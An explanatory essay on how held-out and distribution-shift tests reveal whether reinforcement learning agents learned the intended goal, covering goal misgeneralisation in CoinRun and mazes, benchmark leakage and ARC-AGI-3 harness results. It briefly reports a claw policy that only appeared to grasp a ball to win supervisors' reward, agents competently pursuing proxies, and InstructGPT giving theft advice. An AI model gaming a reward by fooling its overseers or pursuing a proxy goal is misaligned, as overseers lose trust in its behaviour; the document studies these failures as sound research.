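# Testing reinforcement learning agents on unseen situations: what it shows about whether they learned the intended behaviour

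## What it means to test a trained agent from the outside

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Over thousands or millions of these rounds, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that its actions bring in more reward, but nobody shows it the correct action. The agent's policy is the resulting rule, which picks an action for whatever the agent observes. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Designers choose the reward function, the formula that scores the agent's behaviour during training, but they do not write the policy. When training ends, they have a program that scores well by following a rule they have never read, and they still have to find out whether it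 achieves the intended goal, the outcome they wanted.

The usual way to find out is to put the agent somewhere and watch. A game or simulated task normally comes in many concrete versions, and each version, one maze layout with its objects in place, for instance, is a level. Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games from OpenAI, generates its levels by program, and one number, the level seed, determines which level comes up. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard procedure there: train the agent for 25 million steps on a fixed set of 200 levels, then score it on the full range that the generator can produce. The range of levels an agent meets in training, together with how often it meets each kind, is the training distribution. (A level seed is a different thing from a random seed, the number that fixes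 the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's starting weights. Two runs can use the same levels, differ only in random seed, and end with different policies.)

A held-out test runs the agent on levels kept out of training. In the mildest version, the new levels come from the same generator as the old ones. A harsher version introduces a distribution shift, a systematic change to the levels such as longer corridors or a prize in a new place. For a long time neither was routine. Kirk and colleagues point out that much reinforcement learning research scored the policy on exactly the environment it was trained in, which researchers in other branches of machine learning would criticize as testing on the training data.

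### Why high training reward is weak evidence

An agent can get a high training score by rote, so the score alone doesn't show how well it will do on levels it hasn't seen. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on a single level of a Zelda game scored close to the maximum on that level but often did worse than a random policy on others. Training on four levels instead of one raised the test scores only marginally.

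The reward function can also be wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a simulated claw that human supervisors rewarded for grasping a ball. The policy learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera, where it appeared to be grasping the ball, and the supervisors rewarded it. Better scoring would have removed the incentive to do this.

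Even when the scoring is right, an agent can learn the wrong behaviour if the training situations are too uniform to single out the intended policy. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small image classifier, which learns from labelled examples rather than reward, though the same reasoning applies. The network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. The network learned to use position, so it did very well on new pictures from the same source, where the corners were the same, but did no better than random guessing once the shapes were moved.

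This condition, in which several different policies fit the training equally well, is called underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for it in working systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They trained models that were identical except for arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and checked that their ordinary held-out scores matched. They then ran stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs designed to probe one particular aspect of behaviour, and the matched models gave different results. This means the training had not determined how the models would behave on these tests, so their behaviour depended on the arbitrary choices. A mismatch between training and test could have explained a decline shared by all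 the models, but not the differences between them.

### Three policies in a corridor

In a constructed example, an agent starts in cell 1 of a corridor of five cells. A coin lies in cell 5, with a wall behind it. The agent can step left or right and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the coin. It trains only on this level. Policies that earn full reward include "step right four times", "step right until the wall" and "move towards the coin".

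| Policy | Training: 5 cells, start at 1, coin at 5 | Long corridor: 8 cells, start at 1, coin at 8 | Moved coin: 8 cells, start at 4, coin at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right four times" | Ends at 5, gets the coin | Ends at 5, misses the coin | Ends at 8, misses the coin |
| "Right until the wall" | Ends at 5, gets the coin | Ends at 8, gets the coin | Ends at 8, misses the coin |
| "Towards the coin" | Ends at 5, gets the coin | Ends at 8, gets the coin | Ends at 2, gets the coin |

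More training on the same level would not help, because all three policies already make the same moves and collect the same reward. The long corridor distinguishes "right four times" from the other two policies, but it does not distinguish those two from each other. Nor would a thousand more corridors of different lengths, if the coin were always at the right-hand end. A test can distinguish policies only where they act differently, so the number of test levels matters much less than whether the policies make different moves on any of them.

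Moving the coin singles out the agent that heads towards it, but the other two agents fail the test in the same way. Four steps right from cell 4 happens to end at the wall, so the agent that replays a fixed list of moves does the same thing as the agent that heads for the wall. A researcher who ran only this test would know that something had gone wrong, but not which of these two behaviours the agent had learned.

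Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the lesson a formal shape. They start from a proxy, something that goes together with the intended goal in training and can come apart from it later; in the corridor, reaching the right-hand wall is a proxy for reaching the coin. Write $R$ for the intended goal, $\tilde{R}$ for the proxy, both expressed as reward functions, and $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the total reward (with later rewards counting for less) that policy $\pi$ can expect on level $\theta$ under $R$. The level is non-distinguishing if

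$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

that is, if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. The long corridor meets this condition, since nobody can reach the wall there without reaching the coin. The moved-coin corridor violates it and so counts as distinguishing. The definition is lopsided on purpose: what matters is whether a level ever penalises pursuit of the proxy.

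An agent can get a good training score without having learned the intended goal. Suppose total reward per level runs from 0 to 1, and one training level in a hundred distinguishes pursuing the coin from pursuing the proxy. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly and ignores the coin then loses at most 0.01 on average. Real training stops short of the optimum, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if it stops within 0.01 of it, it can return a policy that follows the proxy everywhere, though not that it will.

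### Incompetence, and competence pointed the wrong way

The two bad policies in the corridor fail in different ways. "Right four times" stops halfway down the long corridor, with the coin in plain view. This is a capability failure, because the agent no longer acts competently in the new situation. "Right until the wall" crosses the moved-coin corridor competently but stops at the wall, which is not where the coin is. An agent that stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one shows goal misgeneralisation. The goal its behaviour appears to serve is called its behavioural objective.

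*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one trained agent. The agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in a particular order, which it did not know at the outset. During training, an expert bot visited them in the correct order, so the agent could earn reward by following it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and repeatedly collected penalties, even though it could observe its own past reward. Doing nothing would usually have earned 0 or 1, so the agent's skill made the outcome worse. This is the main reason for distinguishing the two failures.

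Telling them apart takes some care even in a corridor. An agent that stops at cell 5 of the long corridor may be replaying four moves. It may also be heading, quite competently, for the place where the coin used to lie. The start has to move before these differ: from cell 4, the memorised moves end at cell 8, while an agent bound for the old location takes one step and stops. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the same alternatives for a policy that has solved one maze with a fixed start and a fixed goal. Elsewhere it might go to the old goal location, it might have memorised the path and flounder off it, or it might find the goal wherever it is. (The same researchers supplied the best-known full-scale case, an agent in the Procgen game CoinRun that ran past the coin to the end of the level.)

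Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used small mazes to test whether an agent far from its training still has anything as orderly as a behavioural objective. They trained 108 agents to reach one particular coloured shape at a time. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs in all, and counted over 100 episodes which object it reached first. The training reward did not cover such choices. For each agent, they used some of the pairs to fit a single score for each object, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Although this was a toy setting, the agents' choices were orderly enough to support talk of preferences, even though the reward had not fixed what those preferences would be.

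All the evidence so far is behavioural, meaning that it comes from what the agent does and not from its internal workings. The alternative is to examine what the parts of the agent's network compute. The two kinds of evidence can disagree. Langosco and colleagues found that the reward forecasts of a component trained alongside their agent's policy favoured one place, while the agent went on to another. Anyone who can run the agent can collect behavioural evidence, and it bears directly on what the agent will do to its surroundings, but it covers only the situations somebody tried.

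### What a pass may support

Suppose the agent passes its tests. People draw at least three conclusions from a pass, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

The most modest conclusion is that the agent did not just memorise its training levels. Tests in the long corridor are enough to support this. A fixed list of moves can't collect the coin on levels that need different moves, so a good score on a fair number of unseen levels rules out memorisation, provided those levels do require new moves. A good score would not show this if the generator produced near-copies of the training levels.

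A bigger claim is that the agent will act as intended across a stated range of situations, such as all corridors of up to twenty cells with the start and the coin anywhere. The test levels then have to cover that range, including the parts where following a likely proxy would lead the agent away from the intended goal. D'Amour and colleagues describe an ordinary held-out score as a guarantee about aggregate performance on future cases from the same distribution. An average can hide a rare kind of level on which the agent always fails, and the guarantee no longer holds if the distribution changes. The score also applies only to the network tested, since retraining with another random seed may produce a policy that behaves differently. A claim about a range does not depend on why the agent acts as it does. If every coin the agent will ever meet is at the right-hand end, an agent that moves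 right until it reaches the wall acts as intended, and that would be enough for much engineering work.

The third conclusion, that the agent has the intended goal, covers situations outside any range that a tester has sampled. "Towards the coin" and "towards anything round and yellow" lead to the same behaviour in every corridor whose only round yellow object is a coin. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for two goals that cannot be distinguished by behaviour in training but can be by behaviour outside it. A tester can distinguish these two goals by adding a yellow ball, but then has to think of the next rival, because for any finite set of levels, some policies behave the same on all of them and differently elsewhere. Such tests eliminate the rivals that somebody thought to test for, which is useful but establishes less than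 people usually mean when they say that a system wants the right thing.

How much behavioural tests can show about an agent's goal depends on what it means to have a goal. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well in the given setting. They don't require the agent to represent the goal internally, and they accept that several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour. Under this reading, a claim about an agent's goal is a claim about its behaviour across a very wide range of situations, so behavioural tests can at least make progress on it. Ngo and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires a policy to consistently select its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. An agent that works out a route to the coin makes such predictions, but it would produce the same results in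 the corridor table as an agent with only the reflex "step towards the side where the coin is". A maze with a dead end between agent and coin would probably distinguish them. If the reflex also covered dead ends, distinguishing them would take another maze or an examination of the network's internals.

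## New situations drawn from the same source as training

Reinforcement learning researchers were slow to adopt held-out tests, even the mildest kind, which uses new levels from the same source as the training levels. For years the standard benchmark was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari video games, where an agent was scored on the same game it had practised. The games also responded the same way to the same button presses every time, so a program could do well without looking at the screen. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) describe a program, Brute, which searched for good fixed sequences of button presses and at one point beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games.

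Researchers have added randomness when scoring agents so that a memorised list of button presses fails. With "sticky actions", the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new one. With random starts, the agent begins somewhere unexpected. Zhang and colleagues tested whether these changes would also expose a neural network that had memorised its training levels. They built small mazes in which an agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones, and the highest possible score in every maze was 2.1. Agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes all reached that score in training. On unseen mazes of the easiest kind, the leading agents averaged −0.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1 respectively. Yet the agents trained on only ten mazes scored well when the researchers put them back in those mazes with sticky actions or random starts. Only the separate test mazes revealed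 the problem, because the randomness pushed the agents just slightly off course and they could recover.

Another of their experiments shows roughly how much an agent can memorise. In each training maze, the researchers gave every object an even chance of having its value reversed, so nothing learned in one maze was useful in another. Agents still averaged 2.0 on 1,000 of these training mazes, but about −0.1 on unseen ones. So an agent can score near-perfectly on a thousand training levels without having learned anything general.

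### How many levels it takes

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built the game CoinRun to measure this effect. The agent's character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The researchers trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, each for 256 million time steps. They tested every agent on unseen levels from the same generator. The coin is the only source of reward and is always worth the same, so the scores below can be read as percentages of levels completed.

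| Training levels | Three-layer network, training | Three-layer network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The generalisation gap is the difference between an agent's training score and its test score. With 100 training levels, the gap was about 33 points for both networks. It fell below 2 points with 4,000 levels for the deeper network and 16,000 for the three-layer network. In a maze game from the same paper, the gap was still 24 points with 1,000 levels and disappeared only with 128,000. The number of levels needed depends on the game and the network.

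The gap can also shrink because the agent does worse in training. Between 100 and 16,000 levels, the three-layer network's gap fell by 31 points, but about ten of those came from a lower training score. Kirk and colleagues point out that an agent acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero. They recommend reporting the gap alongside the test score.

CoinRun became the first of the 16 games in Procgen. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game and found that the agents strongly overfit small sets in almost all cases. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and unseen levels. Past a certain point, training scores in many games rose as the training set grew, although larger training sets are usually harder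 to fit. The researchers attribute this to easy levels in the large sets, which prepare the agent for harder ones.

They also reproduced the old Atari arrangement by having agents always start on the same first level and reach each new level only by completing the one before. In most of the games, agents became competent over the first several levels, but when the researchers put the levels in random order, the results showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game as a whole.

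For routine use, the Procgen team recommended training on 500 levels, or 200 in the easy mode. This is far fewer than most of the games need. The team deliberately chose a size near the point where generalisation begins to appear, so that a better algorithm would produce a better test score. A Procgen result is therefore mainly a comparison between training methods. A competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 used Procgen for this purpose. Its organisers wrote in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) that they knew of no earlier contest that isolated generalisation across such a broad set of generated tasks.

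### Contexts, and what a seed conceals

Kirk and colleagues' survey supplies a common framework for these experiments. Each level has a context, which settles whatever is particular to that level: its starting layout, its physics, its appearance and what it rewards. The context stays the same for as long as the agent is playing the level. In Procgen it is just the level seed, while in a robot simulator it might be a pair of numbers for friction and gravity. An experimenter chooses a set of training contexts, $C_{\text{train}}$, and a set of test contexts, $C_{\text{test}}$. If $V(\pi;c)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect on the level with context $c$, and $J(\pi;C)$ is the average of $V(\pi;c)$ over the contexts in $C$, then

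$$\text{gap}(\pi) = J(\pi;C_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi;C_{\text{test}}).$$

When a context is only a seed, the experimenter has few choices. Training can use a single level, a small set of levels, or the generator's whole range apart from a few levels held back for testing. Kirk and colleagues found no purely generated benchmark that trains on a single level. Procgen uses a small set. Holding back a few levels is common in benchmarks built for other purposes, such as the grid-world collection MiniGrid. Kirk and colleagues conclude that this last arrangement tests little more than whether an agent has avoided memorising, but they would still like it to become the minimum standard throughout reinforcement learning.

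Controllable environments, where the experimenter sets the factors, allow much more specific tests. Suppose an agent trains with friction varying between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity varying over the same range while friction stays at 1. A test with friction at 0.7 and gravity at 1 stays within the conditions covered in training. A test with both at 0.8 combines values the agent has trained on only separately, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 requires extrapolation, because both values lie outside the training range. A policy could easily pass the first test and fail the other two, and the experimenter would know what had changed each time.

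This is why Kirk and colleagues object to purely generated levels in their survey. In CoinRun, a single seed determines a level's difficulty, the number, length and height of its sections, and how often obstacles appear. If an agent fails a third of the unseen levels, the experimenter can't tell whether longer levels, higher walls or denser obstacles are responsible without labelling the levels or taking the generator apart. Successes are also hard to interpret, because it is difficult to check that a "new" level really contains a combination of features the agent hasn't met. Kirk and colleagues recommend combining generation with direct control over a level's features. In MiniHack, for instance, a researcher can specify as much of a level as the experiment requires and let the generator fill in the rest.

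### What a pass rules out

The best result in the CoinRun table is 98.3% on unseen levels, from agents with an unlimited supply of training levels. Each of these agents encountered about two million different levels, out of more than four billion possible seeds. Memorising particular levels can't explain the score, so the agents must have been following some rule that works on nearly every level this generator produces. The agents trained on 100 levels lacked such a rule.

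The score doesn't show which rule the agent learned. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so seeking the coin and seeking the right-hand end can earn the same reward on every level, as in the corridor. Extra test levels make the estimate of the average score more precise, but they can't show which of the two policies the agent is following.

The level generator therefore determines which proxies a pass can rule out. Cobbe and colleagues made a variant of CoinRun in which several coins are scattered at random across platforms, and the agent sometimes has to retrace its steps to collect them. An agent that only headed right would miss coins on both training and unseen levels. A high score in this variant would therefore be evidence against the agent having learned only to go right, unlike a high score in ordinary CoinRun, even though the levels were split in the same way. Researchers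 can identify the proxies a test won't rule out before training an agent, by listing the features that accompany the reward on every level the generator makes.

### When the test levels are not really new

Even the modest conclusion about memorisation fails if training material has leaked into the test. The more serious danger is that two levels with different seeds have the same content. Accidentally repeated seeds are rarely the cause, since there are billions to draw from.

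In a hypothetical example, a designer draws 1,000 mazes and stores each in four rotations, making 4,000 levels. A random fifth of these become the test set. The chance that a test level's three rotated copies are all in the test set too is about $0.2^3$, or less than 1%, so more than 99% of the test levels have a copy in training. An agent that had memorised the 1,000 designs, and could recognise them when rotated, would pass without being able to solve a new design. Splitting the designs before making the rotations prevents this, because all four copies of a maze then end up in the same set.

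Test levels can also overlap with training levels without being copies of them. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) observe in *Explore-Go* that if a test level starts from a position the agent could have reached during training, even a policy that completely overfits to such positions would appear to generalise perfectly.

Leakage can happen on a larger scale with large language models. In the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The official test puzzles are secret, but the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, argues that secrecy isn't enough to prevent leakage when the secret puzzles closely resemble the public ones. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers with a program, and train on the reasoning that led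 to correct answers, perhaps millions of times over. With so many training puzzles, any secret puzzle may closely resemble one of them.

The foundation, which runs the benchmark, believes that this has happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence is a passage of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to the number 3 as green and the number 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the foundation's prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. This is good evidence that the model had been exposed to a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score came from that familiarity.

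### Unseen games for general agents

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover by playing what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one. The foundation found that people could solve all the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% at the time of release.

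Several of its design choices guard against leakage. According to *Schema* (2026), only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", for tests that the organisers run themselves, and 55 more are for a competition. The foundation also requires each game to differ from the others. It treats two games as probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put end to end. Rotated copies of one maze would presumably fail this check. The foundation now advises making secret sets in general differ systematically from all public examples, which amounts to a deliberate distribution shift.

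CoinRun tests whether a rule the agent has already learned still works. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, each game has new mechanics and a new way to win, so the system has to learn during the test from what it sees and remembers. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore evidence of skill at learning unfamiliar games.

The scoring, which *Schema* sets out, also rewards speed. In a game with $L$ levels, level $l$ carries the weight $w_l = 2l/(L(L+1))$, so later levels count for more and the weights add up to 1. If the human baseline for the level is $h_l$ actions and the system takes $a_l$, its efficiency there is $e_l = (h_l/a_l)^2$, up to a maximum of 1.15. A system that completes the first $k$ levels scores

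$$\min\left(w_1+\dots+w_k,\; w_1e_1+\dots+w_ke_k\right).$$

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline on a level gets a quarter of the credit for it. One that completed every level with ten times the human number of actions would score 1%, so a very low score doesn't necessarily mean that a system failed to solve the games. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), an earlier preview instead ranked entrants by levels completed, used the number of actions only to break ties, and allowed up to 96,000 steps in a game, enough for extensive trial and error.

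### Which system passed?

Scores soon rose above 1%. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the game's frames to the model and the model's actions back to the game. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work.

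The two headline figures are each harness's best result, and they come from different reasoning-effort settings. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 54.8% at "high" and 62.7% at "max". With the adapter, it scored 99.9% and 98.6% at the same settings. Across all six settings, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and never fell below 96.7% with the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the lowest adapter score, which Astra achieved with reasoning effort set to "none" and which was still 34 points above its best Standard result.

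OpenAI had already made a similar observation about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to two settings, one that retains the model's reasoning and one that condenses long conversations. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

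In reinforcement learning, a policy chooses actions based on what the agent has observed, which for an agent with a memory includes what it has kept from earlier turns. Changing what the agent keeps therefore changes the policy, even if every weight in the network stays the same. The September results are test scores for two different policies built on one network. The claim that "GPT-6 Astra generalises to unseen games" leaves out what the agent kept from earlier turns, which was part of what ARC Prize tested.

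Which figure matters depends on the question. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same interface. A comparison that circulated widely after the launch set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web, which had also published it, later pointed out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. For predicting what customers will see, the relevant harness is the one they will use. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should manage under the Standard conditions, and now reports both figures.

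As I understand the difference between the two harnesses, the adapter result is still good evidence of generalisation, because nothing in ARC Prize's description of the adapter is specific to these games.

The low Standard scores are therefore at least partly due to what the model lost between turns. A harness adapted to the benchmark would be different, because its programmers could build in their own understanding of the games. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a setup called PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code. Astra built a maze solver for one game and added modules for combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

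Similar caution applies to a claim by Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents. It reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, against an official score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's figure for its own product. Outside developers can also ordinarily run only the 25 public games, which they are free to study while they build, and success on those games may not carry over. A prize-winning entrant in ARC Prize's 2026 competition found that checks on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score (ARC Prize, 2026).

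ARC Prize acknowledges that all its games, including the secret ones, have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals. In each game, reaching the win condition is also what the designers want the player to do. A system that pursues whatever ends the level would therefore get the same score as one that pursues what its designers want, in either harness and on any number of unseen games.

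## Situations in which the intended goal and a proxy lead to different actions

An experimenter can test whether an agent learned the intended goal or a proxy by building levels on which the two lead to different moves. Langosco and colleagues did this in four games adapted from Procgen. In each, they trained an agent on levels that shared some regularity, then removed the regularity and watched where the agent went, with no further training.

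| Game | Constant in training | Changed in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall | Coin at a random place the agent can reach | Generally ran past the coin to the end |
| Maze I | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese at a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze II | The target is a yellow diagonal line, placed at random | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line, both placed at random | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
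| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The agents usually trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. That is far more levels than the deeper network needed to generalise in the earlier CoinRun experiments, so memorised routes are unlikely to explain these agents' behaviour.

The CoinRun agent kept its skill in the altered levels. It jumped the obstacles, dodged the enemies and then went past the only source of reward in the game. Agents trained with other random seeds behaved the same way. (Whether the agent was heading for the end wall or simply moving right is a further question, which the researchers took up with a wall it could pass through.)

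In Maze I, the walls differed from one maze to the next, so the agent had to learn to navigate unfamiliar layouts, but the cheese was always in the same corner. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and trained agents with regions of size 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because going to the corner no longer guaranteed the cheese. One possible reason is that an agent can head for the corner first and look for the cheese once it gets close, which would lose it little reward in training.

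In Keys and Chests, no proxy matches the intended goal perfectly, even in training. The agent earns reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. When chests are plentiful, every key will open one, so picking up every key is a good habit. In the test levels half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to fetch them, which delayed its reward. Occasionally it even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the habit may have been easier to learn because keys offer a more frequent signal than opened chests.

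### Collecting the coin by accident

An agent heading for the end of a CoinRun level passes many of the places where a coin might lie, so it will sometimes collect one by luck. An agent that ignores the coin therefore gets a misleadingly high raw score. Langosco and colleagues accounted for this by working out how often an agent would collect a coin it couldn't see. Making the coin invisible doesn't affect the agent's skill at jumping and dodging, so any difference between the visible and invisible conditions must come from seeing the coin.

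Even the agent that had only ever found coins at the far end missed them less often than this baseline implied, so seeing a coin seems to have had some effect on it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, averaging the results over ten random seeds. Their agent earned nearly identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible, and they attributed its successes to chance. The two experiments gave different results on whether the coin affected the agent, perhaps because the training differed. In both, the agent usually went to the end of the level.

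Without a baseline, the same behaviour can look like a modest success. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way in *CoinRun* and found that it collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 altered levels. But a policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's extra 3.63 percentage points may only reflect better survival, since the random policy runs into monsters and lava. The random policy is therefore a less exact baseline than the invisible coin, which holds skill constant. Armstrong and colleagues also saw their agent, in one level, keep jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

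### A correct reward and a wrong goal

The CoinRun reward correctly specified the goal of collecting coins. Scoring the unwanted behaviour with the training reward distinguishes this kind of failure from one caused by a faulty reward. With a faulty reward, the unwanted behaviour scores well, as when supervisors gave good ratings to a claw that only appeared to grasp the ball. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin gets no reward.

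Shah and colleagues collected further cases. The most telling is the agent that followed a misleading partner to the wrong spheres, because nobody designed it to fail. It came from another team's project on learning from a partner's example. The agent was rewarded only for its own visits to the spheres, not for staying close to the partner, although training also included a separate task of predicting the partner's relative position. In some training episodes the partner disappeared partway, so the agent had to remember the order of the spheres, but in the test the misleading partner stayed throughout.

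In another example, only the length of the episodes changed between training and testing. An agent on a 14-by-14 grid earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it without a shield. A shielded agent that met a monster destroyed it and used up the shield. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which there were almost always monsters around and shields were worth having. When tested for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters, but then went on collecting the now useless shields at the expense of apples. It still collected some apples, so its behaviour lay somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only while there were monsters. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included monster-free stretches, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

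In a game about chopping trees, the agent's own progress also put it in situations it hadn't seen. It earned a point per tree and learned continuously, with no restarts and no separate test. New trees appeared more often when more were standing. By the published formula, the chance of a new tree was about 0.29 with nine trees left, 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster was always better. As it improved, it cut down every tree in most copies of the game and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave trees standing when few remained. In a version where the minimum chance was zero, the trees never came back. The overchopping could also be called ignorance, since the agent's earlier experience gave it little reason to hold back.

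The problem also occurs without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked examples in which a computer asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression such as *x* + *y* − 3. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. The prompt told it to give the result once all the values were known, but in all ten examples it had been right to ask at least one question first.

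These cases show that the failure can happen with a correct reward, but they are poor evidence of how often it does. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it. They would like someone to vary, one at a time, the features that stay constant in training and estimate what fraction of them lead to this kind of failure.

### Deciding beforehand what the agent should do

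In Maze II, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner. When it didn't, and the red line wasn't in its way, it went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), so colour mattered more to its choice than shape did.

Whether that is a failure depends on what the designers wanted. The reward doesn't settle the question, because in training the yellow object was always the diagonal one. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation if the agent is meant to collect lines, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues, in retelling the experiment, assume that shape was the intended goal. A designer who cared about colour could report the same 89% as a good result. The choices between pairs of coloured shapes that Brown and Young offered their agents in 2026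 similarly reveal what an agent prefers, but nobody can judge the preference right or wrong unless the designers stated their intention beforehand.

CoinRun is an easier case because the game is about collecting coins, so there is little doubt about what the agent should do when the coin moves. In many real tasks, the intended behaviour is less clear. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. The model may have learned to give informative answers to innocent questions and pursued the same goal with a harmful one. But the people who rated answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. In that case, the model was doing what its training rewarded. One of InstructGPT's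 developers guessed that raters probably disagreed about such answers. Shah and colleagues do not conclude which explanation is correct.

To say that an agent generalised badly under a correct reward, one has to know how that reward would have scored the alternatives. In CoinRun, the rules specify this. When the reward comes from human raters, researchers would have to show them a refusal next to the advice and record which they preferred, ideally before testing the model.

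### Thinking of the proxy

The experimenter also has to suspect a particular proxy before building levels that expose it. Moving the coin, for example, tests the suspicion that the agent might be following the coin's usual position. Langosco and colleagues took the idea for Maze I from Evan Hubinger and the idea for Keys and Chests from Matthew Barnett, who had each proposed the set-up as a way to produce this sort of failure. For a less familiar system, experimenters may have no suspected proxies to start from.

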